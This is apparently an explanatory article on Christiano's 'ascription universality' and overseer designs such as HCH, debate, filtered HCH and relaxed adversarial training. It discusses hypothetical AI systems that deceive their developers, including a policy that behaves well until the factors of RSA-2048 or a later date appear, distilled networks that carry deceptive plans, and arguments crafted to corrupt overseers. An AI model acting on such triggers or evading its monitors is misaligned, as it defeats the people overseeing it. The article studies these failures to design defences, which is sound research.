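Here argmax means the string a with the highest score among all strings about as long as C's description. If the question is whether the essay is original, the best advice might be the title of the copied book and a page number. If the strings are 200 bits long, there are about 10^60 of them. No physical computer could score them all, but the definition assumes the best one is available.

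The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains how much less computation a universal overseer needs if we assume perfect optimisation. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. One agent has studied fixed-point theorems, another has studied neural networks, and a third has tried to predict how democratic institutions will respond. The overseer has to match whatever each of them justifiably concludes. On its own, it would have to repeat all three lines of work, but perfect optimisation lets it pick out the agent whose arguments matter most, and it then needs only about as much computation as that agent used.

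Perfectly played debate saves work in a similar way, because a debater presents only the most important considerations and raises others if its opponent asks. Christiano hoped that a debate of n rounds would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of *alternation*. A round of alternation is a switch from one player to the other in a statement such as "White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a move that wins."

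Shah noted that after a computation is selected, the overseer still has to put its result in plain English, even when the computation encodes it in another form, as a detailed physical simulation would. He was not sure this would work.

The *practical* version drops the assumption of perfect optimisation and lets A use C as a hint. If C is the training run of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate whose debaters share the network's weights and activations throughout training.

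| | Idealised universality | Practical universality |
|---|---|---|
| What A[C] depends on | C's complexity only | C's complexity, and C itself |
| How A[C] finds the best argument or advice | Perfect optimisation | Training, which may fall short of the best |
| Debate | Perfect debaters, with a length set by C's complexity | Debaters trained jointly with C, who can cite single training examples |
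| HCH | Max-HCH, or HCH with the best advice | Max-HCH trained jointly with C, or HCH with tools for interpreting C |

Christiano does not expect any practical version to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. This splits the problem into whether the procedure would work with perfect optimisation, and whether shared weights or interpretability tools are good enough to replace perfect optimisation. He thought no practical candidate was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. He still preferred to learn what universality requires in the idealised case before dealing with algorithmic difficulties.

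### Whether the observer's trust is enough

The definition requires only that the observer trust A[C], which may still be wrong. Christiano thinks nobody could meet a definition that required A[C] to be right, and that trust is what people need in practice. If C forms a plan to trick A[C], an observer for whom A[C] is universal doesn't expect the plan to succeed. People worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad. He thinks a technique that removes those reasons deals with the problem that motivated it, even though bad things might still happen.

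When a commenter asked whether "doesn't expect" means a probability below one half, Christiano answered that it means something stronger. If C is up to something and A[C] can't tell, then learning that C is up to something gives the observer no evidence that harm is coming. In his example of a computer design with a hidden backdoor, A[C] knows about the backdoor if it would let an attacker take over. C can still get lucky by acting on an assumption that A[C] considers silly but that turns out to be true. Someone who tries enough computations will eventually find a lucky one, so Christiano would then apply the definition to the whole process, including the selection.

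Under a definition based on the observer's trust, the overseer still has to account for methods that the observer has reason to trust but doesn't understand. Christiano's example is a program that searches for a simple rule to label images, keeps one that works on its training set, and applies it to a new picture. The rule might depend on a particular curve that is common in pictures of dogs. An observer who has never heard of this curve still has reason to trust the rule, because it worked on the training set. A[C] therefore has to know whatever the rule implies about the new picture.

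Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, was not satisfied with Christiano's case for subjective trust. He first took it to mean that a risk doesn't matter as long as people can't see it, even if they would see it by being smarter or more thorough. Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that the condition has to hold whatever finite information the observer receives about the beliefs of A[C] and C, so no amount of research into the two systems would turn up evidence of the risk. Shimi found this condition far stronger than the one he had first understood. He was still unsure that it was enough, but no longer thought the argument was trivially wrong.

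Hubinger's answer covers less than "whatever research we do", because Φ describes only the two tables of beliefs. A chemist might independently discover that a plan's by-product is poisonous, even though neither A[C] nor C was ascribed any belief about this. That discovery changes the observer's perspective 𝔼, and a verdict reached from the old perspective need not hold from the new one.

The choice of perspective also limits who can rely on a guarantee. Christiano might accept that a debate is universal if he judges it himself. If someone else judged it, he could accept this only if he believed that the judge knew everything he knows. Similarly, a company's engineers might conclude that their AI system serves its users' interests reasonably well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano thinks this is normal for any product. The engineers can reduce the disagreement by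 building a system that defers to the user's beliefs, but at some point they have to rely on their own beliefs.

### Arguments that persuade without being true

Shah's main worry about the idealised version is that the most convincing argument might be convincing for the wrong reasons. Suppose a claim is false, but a judge would wrongly accept one in every 100,000 arguments for it. A randomly chosen argument will almost never mislead this judge. But if a perfect optimiser looks for the best advice by searching a million independent arguments for the most persuasive one, the chance that it finds a misleading argument is over 99.99 per cent.

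Shah says the definition does not rule this out, because it depends only on whether the observer trusts A[C]. That seems right when the observer would fall for the same arguments. But an observer who foresees the problem will expect A[C] to be too confident in false claims, so the two sides of the equation will differ and A[C] will not be universal from her perspective.

Christiano did not think any of his idealised candidates would be universal if people had to respond to arbitrary inputs, because complex enough inputs are likely to make people behave badly. He proposed showing each person only a small range of inputs, all of which that person could respond to reasonably.

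In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls a sequence of messages an *attack* if it makes a person stop cooperating. For example, an argument might convince the person to sabotage the group they work with. Ten copies of that person would not help, since the argument would convince all ten. Christiano hopes to split each complex question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so that the group can safely handle an input that would corrupt any one member.

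This needs a measure of complexity under which the pieces really are simpler than the whole. Christiano imagines picking questions at random by some harmless process and lets µ(Q) be the probability that it produces Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so rarer questions are more complex. Half the time, the process invents a question and then picks one of the N sub-questions that would arise in answering it. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If all the questions that lead to a given sub-question have a total probability of P, the process produces that sub-question with a probability of at least P/2N. The sub-question is therefore simpler than any parent question that accounts for less than 1/2N of P. When N is 16, nobody who sees only the sub-question should be able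 to guess the parent with a probability above 1 in 32, so each split has to discard about five bits of information. Christiano says this can't be the right definition of complexity and expects a better one.

He also estimated how thoroughly people could test for attacks. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He thinks people who look for attacks deliberately might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance, so they could feasibly check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. These are guesses about a careful, well-briefed person. A group may still behave badly even if every member behaves well. For example, one person might innocently ask what the user wants,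 and another what behaviour would best achieve it, and together they may have built a dangerous optimiser.

### Judging from a poorer perspective

The group also loses some of its abilities when questions are split so finely. Someone who has learned to translate by reading thousands of sentences may be unable to explain how they do it, and can use the skill only on a whole sentence. If no member ever sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an *impoverished overseer*, which can respond only to something like the billion most common questions. He thinks this might be acceptable if the group learns to make good use of outside information, including human experts. It is an open question whether large groups of such overseers would still be universal.

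The restricted overseer cannot be universal from an ordinary person's perspective, because a universal overseer has to know everything the observer knows, and an ordinary person knows things the restricted overseer has lost. It could be called universal only from a perspective that lacks the same knowledge.

The commenter who had asked about the word "expect" objected to relying on such a perspective. Christiano acknowledged that if the poorer perspective reveals no trick, there may be none, or the perspective may be too weak to reveal it. The commenter thought that sensible people distrust perspectives poorer than their own by default, and that Christiano had left out a large part of the formalisation by not explaining why they should trust one.

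Christiano replied with an example. Suppose someone shows you that you would expect a particular AI system to do good if you knew little chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly happy with that. The system might cause a chemical disaster that you would foresee if you knew chemistry, but overall you should expect not to have a safety problem.

Christiano's argument works best when the missing knowledge is unrelated to the system's goal. Training that rewards outputs for looking good will tend to steer the system towards subjects on which the overseer is weak, and problems might then collect in chemistry. Christiano agreed that an overseer universal only from an impoverished perspective "may or may not be OK". He saw the whole difficulty as a defect of the definition, but added that any formal proof of safety would probably have to use such a perspective, because nobody could write all their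 knowledge into a proof.

### Searches that survive only as a lookup table

Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* shows that it matters where one draws the boundary of C. He treats universality as a kind of honesty: a system's stated beliefs should be at least as informative as the beliefs one could ascribe to it in any other way. A system that secretly plans to deceive its programmers fails this test, because someone who examined its planning would learn something missing from its answers.

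Suppose this system is replaced by a lookup table that stores its output for every possible input. The table takes exactly the same deceptive actions, but there is no planning inside it to examine. Someone who ascribes beliefs only from internal processing may find nothing hidden and conclude that the table is safe.

Hubinger thinks something similar could easily happen in real AI systems, although none is one enormous table. Much of the optimisation behind a network's outputs happens during training, and the finished network may retain the results without the process. The risk is greatest in *distillation*, where developers train one system to reproduce the behaviour of another, as iterated amplification does in every round. If the more powerful system being imitated chose its outputs for a harmful purpose, the trained network could carry out that purpose without representing it.

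Christiano replied that his definition gives the right result if applied to the right computation. A table of stored responses is easy to dominate because it has few beliefs of its own, but the overseer needs to match the process that produced the table, which may be hard to dominate. Hubinger likewise thinks the definition is easy to repair in principle, by including the beliefs of any systems that helped create the one being examined. In practice, fully understanding a finished network's internals might not be enough unless researchers could understand its training equally well.

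Covering the training process also changes what "slightly more powerful than C" means. A network may take a second to produce an essay after months of training on thousands of processors. If C is the whole training run, a constant multiple of C's compute is a constant multiple of the compute used over those months. Developers could perhaps spread this computation over all the essays the network later writes, but they could not safely judge the first one with only a few seconds of computation.

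### An open problem

Christiano chose the awkward name "ascription universality" partly to mark the definition as preliminary and to save better names for improved definitions. He thought it was good enough to guide the next steps in research, and expected to replace it before anyone built a system that met it. He said Hubinger's version, which compares a system's statements with its hidden beliefs, was probably the better approach in the long run, though harder to use in his arguments. Geoffrey Irving, then his colleague at OpenAI, was calling a similar property "belief closure".

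In 2020, Shimi read the definition as a partial answer to an open problem in which the main task is to find the right concept. People have intuitions about what it would mean to understand everything a computation knows, and need a definition that captures them, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem was already a precise statement and needed a proof. Shimi valued Christiano's essay more for posing this problem than for its formula. He also remarked that almost nobody was discussing universality, although Shah and Hubinger considered it one of the most exciting ideas in the field.

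No formal work since the 2021 restatement appears to have completed the definition, and nobody seems to have proved that any family of overseers satisfies it. Christiano hoped that a better version would define *justified* belief directly and so not depend on an observer. He noted that philosophers had worked at length on very similar problems without making the kind of progress he needed, and he did not see where to begin.

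## What a universal overseer could and could not guarantee

If someone built a family of overseers that an observer judged to be ascription universal, what she could conclude about an AI system would depend on how its developers used the overseer. Christiano worked through several uses when he proposed the definition. The simplest is to let the overseer set the rewards in training.

### From dominance to the right incentives

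Let U(a) be the true value of an action a. The overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of that value,

r(a) = 𝔼ᴬ[U(a)],

where 𝔼ᴬ is the table of the overseer's stated beliefs. Suppose the agent picks a₁ over a₂. The argument that it chose well has three steps:

1. The agent always picks the action with the higher reward, so r(a₁) > r(a₂). Call this fact Φ.
2. The overseer dominates every set of beliefs reasonably ascribed to the agent, so an observer who learns Φ adopts the overseer's estimates. That is, 𝔼[U(a₁) | Φ] = 𝔼[r(a₁) | Φ], and likewise for a₂.
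3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[r(a₁) − r(a₂) | Φ], which is greater than zero.

The observer therefore expects a₁ to be the better action. She would still expect this after learning more about the agent's beliefs, because dominance holds for every nice Φ. This is how universality solves informed oversight. In the earlier essay example, a universal overseer would rate the copied essay 0 instead of 8, so the agent would do better to write the original one, which would be rated 6.

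The argument also covers an agent that tries a thousand drafts and submits the one with the highest rating. The top rating in a large batch is normally too high, because the winner tends to be a draft that the rater overrated. But dominance has to hold even given the fact that this draft has the highest rating in the overseer's table, so the overseer must already have allowed for the effect. In a reply under *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano makes a similar point about a computation that exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as excessive optimism about some kinds of activity. A[C] would know about the flaw, so if it kept reasoning that way, it would in some sense endorse doing so.

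Each step depends on assumptions. Step 1 assumes that the agent maximises reward, but training only tends to produce actions that earned high rewards. It also assumes that nothing has changed since training, because a trained agent in a new kind of situation may not choose the action the overseer would have rewarded most.

Step 2 requires the agent's choice to count as a nice property. This is not obvious, because Φ can describe only the two tables of beliefs, and "the agent submitted a₁" is an event in the world. It becomes a statement about the tables if we treat the agent as trying to earn reward and ascribe to it the belief that a₁ earns more. A strict preference is then an open property. An exact tie is not open, but "the two rewards are within 0.001 of each other" is an open property, and it implies that the observer expects the two actions to be equally good to within 0.001. It is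 unclear whether a property that refers to a huge network's choice is also "simple to define", since Christiano sets no limit on how long the definition may be.

Shah finds this application of universality the most convincing and the main reason to care about the idea. The assumption about change since training limits this application the most.

### A policy that waits for a number

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public contest called the RSA Factoring Challenge, is the product of two large primes. Anyone can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but nobody is known to have found the correct ones. Christiano imagines an agent with the policy "behave well until an input contains the factors of RSA-2048, then behave badly". Its developers don't know the factors, so the agent behaves well throughout training. If someone publishes the factors years later and they appear in an input,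 the agent will start behaving badly.

The derivation holds for every action this agent takes in training. Each one is good, and the overseer rewards it correctly. Universality ensures that the overseer knows what the agent knows now, but the agent may not know that it will misbehave. It can have a rule for what to do when it sees certain digits without having any belief about whether those digits will ever appear or what will follow.

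A different agent might have the same policy because it plans to deceive its developers and chose the factors as a safe signal. That agent does have a belief about its future conduct, and a universal overseer would share it. If the agent did this planning during training and only the rule remains, the overseer would have to be universal with respect to the whole training run, as Hubinger argued in *Nuances with ascription universality*. Even then, the overseer would have to penalise the agent for its policy, because nothing is wrong with the action the overseer is rating.

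Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish two settings in which developers might want a guarantee. In a low-stakes setting, no single action is catastrophic, so good average performance is enough. In a high-stakes setting, one action can be catastrophic, so developers need to avoid the worst failures. The argument that universality leads to correct incentives suits the low-stakes setting but gives little basis for a guarantee in the high-stakes one.

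Testing can help if failures are random. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that has some fixed, unknown chance of behaving unacceptably at each step. If every value of that chance is equally plausible beforehand, and the model gets through n training steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in m steps of use is

m / (n + m + 1).

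After a million steps without a failure, the probability of a failure is about 1 per cent in the next 10,000 steps and about 50 per cent in the next million. This calculation assumes that steps in use are drawn from the same distribution as steps in training. A trigger breaks that assumption, and it can be something less unusual than RSA-2048, such as the date. Hubinger mentions this example, and a model trained on web text could use the date to tell whether its training is over.

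### Describing situations that nobody can construct

Developers usually address rare failures with *adversarial training*, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train the model on them. This doesn't work on the RSA-2048 policy, because an adversary could understand the policy perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it.

Christiano proposes letting the adversary submit a *pseudo-input*, which is a description of a situation rather than the situation itself. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. The overseer then uses what it knows about the model to judge whether the model would behave unacceptably in such a situation, and training penalises the model if so.

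"Unacceptable" is meant to be narrower than "bad", so honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable. Christiano wants a standard that doesn't make a hard task much harder to meet, and he wants developers to be content with a model that always meets the standard and earns high rewards on average. He also requires that a model can behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty, and that an adversary can find a pseudo-input on which the model fails, if one exists. The first of these requirements rules out pseudo-inputs like "a situation in which the model decides to kill everyone", because every model fails on that one by definition.

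*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces this ban with a probability. For a pseudo-input α, the overseer estimates how likely α is to come true when the model is in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty is the largest product the adversary can find:

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α).

If RSA-2048 has a 1 per cent chance of being factored in the relevant period, and the overseer is 90 per cent sure that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is the product, 0.009. The pseudo-input "The model decides to kill everyone" now adds almost no penalty for a good model, because misbehaviour is certain if the description is true, but the chance of it being true is close to 0. The largest product cannot exceed the true probability of unacceptable behaviour, but it can be much lower. If a model has ten separate triggers,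 each with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring, an adversary that names one of them accounts for only about a tenth of the total probability of misbehaviour.

This moves most of the work from the adversary to the overseer, which must estimate what a model would do in a situation that nobody can show it. Hubinger thinks this may be possible because the overseer need only consider conditions that the model can recognise. If the overseer is an amplified version of the model, it should be able to recognise them too.

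But using an amplified version of the model creates a *recursion problem*, because the overseer is then a person helped by copies of the model, which are untrustworthy if the model is. Developers could instead use an older version they already trust, provided it catches problems before the newer version has learned to deceive it. If the older version finds unacceptable behaviour, developers can test a saved version from halfway through the intervening training, keep halving the interval until they find where the behaviour began, and retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved versions, the search takes about ten tests.

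The overseer also has to judge correctly, which is much harder for good models than for bad ones. It should start out very doubtful, and some doubt is enough to reject a model, but to accept one it has to become nearly certain that no plausible situation would make the model misbehave. Oversight therefore requires a model that is acceptable, about as capable as its rivals, and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is acceptable. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. The judgment is harder still if a model isn't deceptive now but would become so with more time to think or more information, because the overseer would have to predict that change.

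Universality defines what the overseer has to achieve here, though Hubinger finds it both too strong and not specific enough. It is too strong because the overseer only has to be trusted on subjects that affect its verdict. But those are mostly questions about the model's own internals, on which the overseer would have to be better informed than the model. Universality is not specific enough because dominance concerns expectations, which gives researchers little idea of which tools would reveal the information they need. A model might also contain its trigger in a scrambled form, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general.

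Christiano has one reason for optimism. A model must use its intelligence to do serious harm on purpose, and training builds intelligence only in parts of the model that do something during training. The RSA-2048 condition may never be met in training, but the model would carry out the attack with planning that it also uses for other purposes on ordinary data, where an overseer could study it.

Shah had doubted an earlier version of the scheme but became much more hopeful after clearing up two confusions. He realized that pseudo-inputs, which borrow a technique from formal verification, make the adversary's job easier. He also realized that the interpretability tools are meant for the overseer or the adversary, which, unlike unaided people, can grow more capable along with the model. He still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability.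 But the training only has to find the cases where a model works against people, and he thought these might form a more natural category that is easier to identify. Even success in every observed case would not rule out a failure of the RSA-2048 kind.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

So far the overseer has trained an agent by rewarding its actions. Developers could instead build a planner by combining predictive models, a utility function that scores possible futures, and a standard search method that looks for the plan with the best predicted score. Christiano suggests using iterated amplification or HCH to learn the models and the utility function, and thinks universality would be useful for both.

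The first use concerns predictive models that have aims of their own. A common theoretical method of prediction considers every program that could have generated the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. This weighting is the *universal prior*, and *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from the claim that it is "malign". In its example, people ask a predictor what someone would conclude after a year of thinking in a sealed room, then act on the answer. Some of the short programs might simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could predict accurately for years to gain trust, then give a false answer when it mattered.

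One reader, commenting on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, doubts that this argument would survive an attempt to formalise it. The reader also points out that nobody could run the full method in our universe, and that the argument may or may not apply to an approximation.

If the threat is real, a universal HCH could meet it in two ways. It could screen the models one at a time. A model with hostile aims contains information about those aims, so HCH would know them too and could discard the model. Or HCH could supply the initial weights. Because HCH is universal, its weights should be at least as good as any a hostile model relies on, so hostile models would predict worse than HCH's models as a group and lose influence. Suppose HCH's models give the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 each time and a hostile model gives it 0.5. After 100 outcomes, the hostile model's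 weight relative to theirs has fallen by a factor of about 80 million. However, a hostile model that predicts exactly as well as HCH until the critical moment loses no influence, so this method also requires such models to start with very little weight.

The second use concerns the utility function. Suppose the predictive model is a detailed physics simulation that predicts where every atom will be under each of two plans for rebuilding a town. For the planner to choose between them, the utility function has to identify the people among the atoms and determine whether they are happy. Universality is at least necessary for this, because the utility function needs access to any information in the model that bears on the choice.

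Universality is enough for HCH to score the plan only if the simulation *knows* that the people are happy. If a reasonable procedure can ascribe that belief to the simulation, a universal HCH must share it and can use it to score the plan. But someone might object that inferring happiness from atoms is difficult, and that the procedure did this work rather than the simulation, so the ascription isn't reasonable. HCH could then be universal without knowing which plan leaves people better off. Christiano's definition doesn't specify which reading of "know" applies. A generous reading gives a guarantee that planners could use, but HCH may be unable to meet it. A strict reading makes universality easier to achieve but leaves the utility function without the facts it needs.

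### HCH as a check on its own work

All these uses depend on HCH being safe, which is doubtful for a tree that might contain 10^100 people. Ideas that people tend to repeat would spread through the tree, and selection among those ideas could be far stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. This might lead to a harmful process that no one in the tree intended or noticed.

Christiano proposes *filtered HCH*, a pair of functions that call each other. The first, Filtered-HCH, answers questions in the usual way, by sending sub-questions to further copies of itself. Before returning an answer, it passes the full transcript of the work to the second function, Filter. If Filter rejects the transcript, the caller receives the symbol ⟂ instead of an answer.

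Filter first uses filtered-HCH to find the best argument that something in the transcript is harmful. It then asks filtered-HCH whether, given that argument, the transcript should count as harmful. It does this three times and takes the majority verdict. The people checking treat the whole transcript as untrusted, unlike people in the original tree, who rely on the sub-answers they receive.

If some process within the tree has found a way to corrupt its readers, it in some sense knows why the method works. The hope is that filtered-HCH is universal with respect to such processes, so that it also knows why the method works and can block the answer.

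How much this helps depends on how often the checks themselves go wrong. Let ε be the chance that an HCH computation with budget n becomes harmful. A check needs a larger budget, kn, so suppose its chance of going wrong is kε. Write p for kε. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which is about 3(kε)² when kε is small. A harmful answer can get out only if the majority verdict is wrong, so this is an upper limit on the chance of that happening.

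| Chance that the original goes wrong (ε) | Budget factor (k) | Chance that one check fails (kε) | Chance that the majority fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 3 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 840 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 36 |

In the first row, filtering makes the limit more than 3,000 times smaller than ε. In the last row, the limit is higher than ε, so filtering may not help. Filtering is guaranteed to help only if 3k²ε is less than 1, so the gap between the overseer's budget and the computation's matters here too. The method also depends on asking a yes-or-no question, because three people can decide by majority vote whether a transcript is harmful, but they can't combine three essays that way.

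This assumes that each check fails at random, regardless of what the transcript contains or what the other checks decided. But the same kind of person reads the same transcript all three times. Suppose that one transcript in 100,000 contains an argument that persuades every reader to approve it, and that the checks never fail otherwise. A single check then fails once in 100,000 times, as in the first row, and so does the majority. Repeating the check therefore doesn't help, and the upper limit is ten times ε. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the same point about requiring several models to agree, which helps only if their failures are fairly independent. An optimiser looking for a way past the filter would also search for exactly these transcripts, so they could turn up much more often than random sampling suggests.

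Christiano suggests that in this case perhaps only a small part of the computation can be harmful at once, because the people in the tree are well-meaning and any harmful process has to run on top of them. A small filtered HCH might then detect that part while being too small for the harmful process to run inside it. Shah wrote that he particularly didn't understand this step. He wanted a concrete example of how harmful optimisation could arise among people who each see only inputs they can handle safely.

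## Kinds of reasoning an overseer might fail to match

All these uses of universality assume that an overseer can match whatever reasoning a computation uses. Christiano applied the idea to four kinds of reasoning in an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, with HCH as the overseer, and warned that the discussion was extremely informal.

In three of his cases, the computation C is a search like the one that found a rule for labelling images. C tries programs until one, f, correctly answers a set of historical questions, and then runs f on new questions.

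Suppose f forecasts whether the stock market will rise and has a good record over 1,000 days. As with the image rule, this record gives an observer reason to trust f even if she doesn't know why it works. An overseer that ignored f would therefore not dominate C.

The overseer can easily match f's forecasts by running f. But f may reach a forecast through other conclusions, for example that a particular bank is about to fail. If f's track record is also a reason to believe those conclusions, the overseer has to know them too, and f may not store them in a form people can read.

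### Deduction

In the easiest case, f reasons in steps a person could follow. It combines the facts in a question with some axioms and deduces an answer. Christiano's examples of axioms are the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The beliefs ascribed to C are the statements f deduces.

HCH can match these beliefs if it can see the historical data. It follows f's deductions to work out how probable the data would be if the axioms were true. It then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis against its rival by how many times more probable the data is under the hypothesis than under the rival.

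For example, suppose the axiom is that Bob's eyes twitch in 60 per cent of his bluffs and 20 per cent of his honest bets, and the rival hypothesis is that they twitch in 40 per cent of both. His eyes twitched in 30 of 50 past bluffs and 10 of 50 past honest bets. The axiom makes this record about 5,600 times as probable as the rival does. Even if HCH began with odds of 100 to 1 against the axiom, it would end with odds of about 56 to 1 in favour. It can then make f's deductions itself. If Bob bluffs half the time and his eyes twitch on a new hand, the chance that he is bluffing is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent.

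f's track record supports only the axioms that affected its predictions. If f also contains the axiom that Bob never bluffs on Sundays, and the data include no Sunday hands, f's success gives no one, including the observer, a reason to believe that axiom, so HCH can safely leave it out.

The argument assumes that people understand the terms in the axioms. Christiano notes that the axioms might instead use alien concepts, which HCH would then have to translate, as it does in the next case.

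### Modelling

Now suppose f answers questions by simulation. It sets up a physical situation, uses a model M to predict how the situation changes over time, and reads the answer from the final state. HCH can test M as it tested the axioms, by working out how well M predicts the data.

This doesn't give HCH all the beliefs that a procedure might ascribe to C. If M simulates a room atom by atom and Alice is in it, the simulation determines whether she is about to stand up. Christiano assumes here that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about Alice to C, although his definition leaves this unclear. HCH has only the positions of the atoms. To learn about Alice, it needs a *bridging hypothesis*, a proposed rule for translating facts about atoms into facts about people.

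HCH can get evidence for a bridging hypothesis in two ways. It can check whether the hypothesis explains facts people already have. If the hypothesis picks out certain atoms as Alice's mouth, the air around those atoms should vibrate when a recording of the room contains her voice. It can also check whether the hypothesis fits what people know about the thing it identifies. Alice is in one place at a time and doesn't pass through tables, so a hypothesis that places her in two corners at once is wrong.

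The unproven step is that HCH has enough resources to search for the right rule. Christiano hopes this search isn't much harder than the one that found M. He reasons that f had to answer questions about high-level facts, so it must already contain part of the translation. This helps most if the historical questions were about people. If they were all about the temperature of the room, f would need to convert atoms into temperatures, and nothing in it would help HCH find Alice.

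In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine that aliens simulating our universe hand us the code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code, but perhaps only a few years to find themselves in the running simulation, because the right correspondence might "click into place". But the correspondence may also grow more complex as the model becomes more detailed. Rules for finding people among solid objects are simpler than rules for finding them among molecules, and rules that start from atoms or fields may be more complex again. They see no obvious upper limit on this complexity, though they add that the physical world could not keep supplying deeper levels of detail forever.

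They also want a general account of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model. The feeling that a correspondence suddenly makes sense is not such an account.

### Alien reasoning

People are familiar with deduction and simulation, but for his third case Christiano invented a method that works in an unfamiliar way. His f forecasts the stock market by filling in a *matrix* (a table of numbers) and reading off one entry.

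Each row and each column of the matrix corresponds to a statement. The entry for a pair of statements is meant to be the probability that both are true, so each diagonal entry is the probability of a single statement. For example, suppose the three statements are a fact already known to be true, "the market will rise", and "the central bank will cut interest rates". Suppose also that a cut always makes the market rise.

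| | Known fact | Market rises | Rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known fact** | 1 | p | q |
| **Market rises** | p | p | q |
| **Rate cut** | q | q | q |

Here p is the probability of a rise and q is the probability of a cut. The known fact is certain, so the probability that it and another statement are both true is the probability of the other statement. A cut guarantees a rise, so the probability of both a cut and a rise is q.

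The matrix must also be *positive semidefinite*. This means that for any weighted sum of the statements' truth values (1 or 0), with positive or negative weights, the expected square that the matrix implies is never negative. In this example, the condition is that q is at least 0 and p is between q and 1.

Many matrices satisfy these constraints. From these, f picks the one with the largest logarithm of the determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. The determinant here is

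q × (p − q) × (1 − p).

The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. That gives q = 1/3 and p = 2/3, and f forecasts a rise with 67 per cent probability. The factors are the probabilities of the three possible situations: a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither. So f assigns them equal probabilities, which is sensible for someone who knows nothing else.

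In practice, the matrix might have thousands of rows and no labels. Christiano chose this method partly because there is an argument that its matrices should tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think a universal overseer can rely on having that argument. Finding the argument is an extra problem that might be much harder than finding f, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than f. Other methods that work may have no such argument. The overseer therefore has to learn from f's track record that f can be trusted, and then work out what the rest of the matrix means.

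### Two explanations for the price of one

In the small example, HCH can tell from f's output that the second row is about the market. To find out what the third row is about, it can test labels. If the row stood for "a large bank will fail", the constraint would mean that the market rises whenever a large bank fails, which is false. With the label "the central bank will cut rates", the constraint follows from something HCH already believes.

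That isn't enough to determine the label, because a tax cut might also always make the market rise. HCH would have to compare the row's entry with events over many days to see whether it was higher before rate cuts or before tax cuts. HCH would lack this evidence if nobody recorded such events, or if the row stands for something people have no word for.

Even the right labels don't yet give HCH a reason to believe the unchecked entries. Christiano describes how a Bayesian reasoner might come to believe them. It starts by learning that f makes good predictions. As a bare claim this has a low prior probability, because it includes a full description of f, so the reasoner looks for a more probable explanation. Suppose it finds a labelling that explains f's constraints. It could then combine the labelling with either of two claims:

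- If someone applies the constraints that the labelling implies and maximises the log-determinant, the resulting matrix makes good predictions.
- The real world tends to be in states that, under this labelling, matrices with a higher log-determinant describe.

The first claim is that a procedure works, which would be a coincidence if the matrix did not describe the world. The second claim is about the world, and it explains both why f's constraints match what people know and why its forecasts come true. Christiano hopes that this makes the second claim simpler than a pair of separate claims. Shortening an explanation by one bit roughly doubles its prior probability, so saving 10 bits would multiply it by about 1,000. A reasoner who accepts the second claim has grounds to believe the whole matrix, including the entries that nobody has checked.

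Much of this is unproven. Nobody has shown that the shorter explanation is the true one exactly when people would believe it on reflection. Christiano again hopes that finding the labelling is not much harder than finding f, but here he gives no further reason. A candidate f can be scored on every historical question, while a labelling can be scored only on facts that people happen to know about the other rows. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to match 1,000 rows with 1,000 candidate labels, so HCH could not simply try them all.

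Christiano also admits that he has no formal version of Bayesian reasoning that applies to this setting. The output of f is a mathematical fact, and standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about it. The argument relies on his intuition about how a reasonable Bayesian should behave.

### A reasoner that designs another

In the fourth case, trust comes from understanding why a method should work rather than from its track record. This is why people often trust a computer program after only modest testing. For example, someone who writes an automated mathematician that outputs only results whose proofs pass a proof checker has good reason to trust those results before seeing any. A trained agent might similarly use what it has learned to design a new method of reasoning and adopt it with little or no testing.

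Suppose C contains a process f that designs a new reasoner g. An observer trusts g because she trusts f, and f has reasons to expect g to work. Since g is new, HCH has no track record to judge it by. But if HCH already dominates f, it knows everything f knows about g, including why g should work. HCH then faces the same problem of matching a reasoner as before, but it starts with f's knowledge as well as the observer's.

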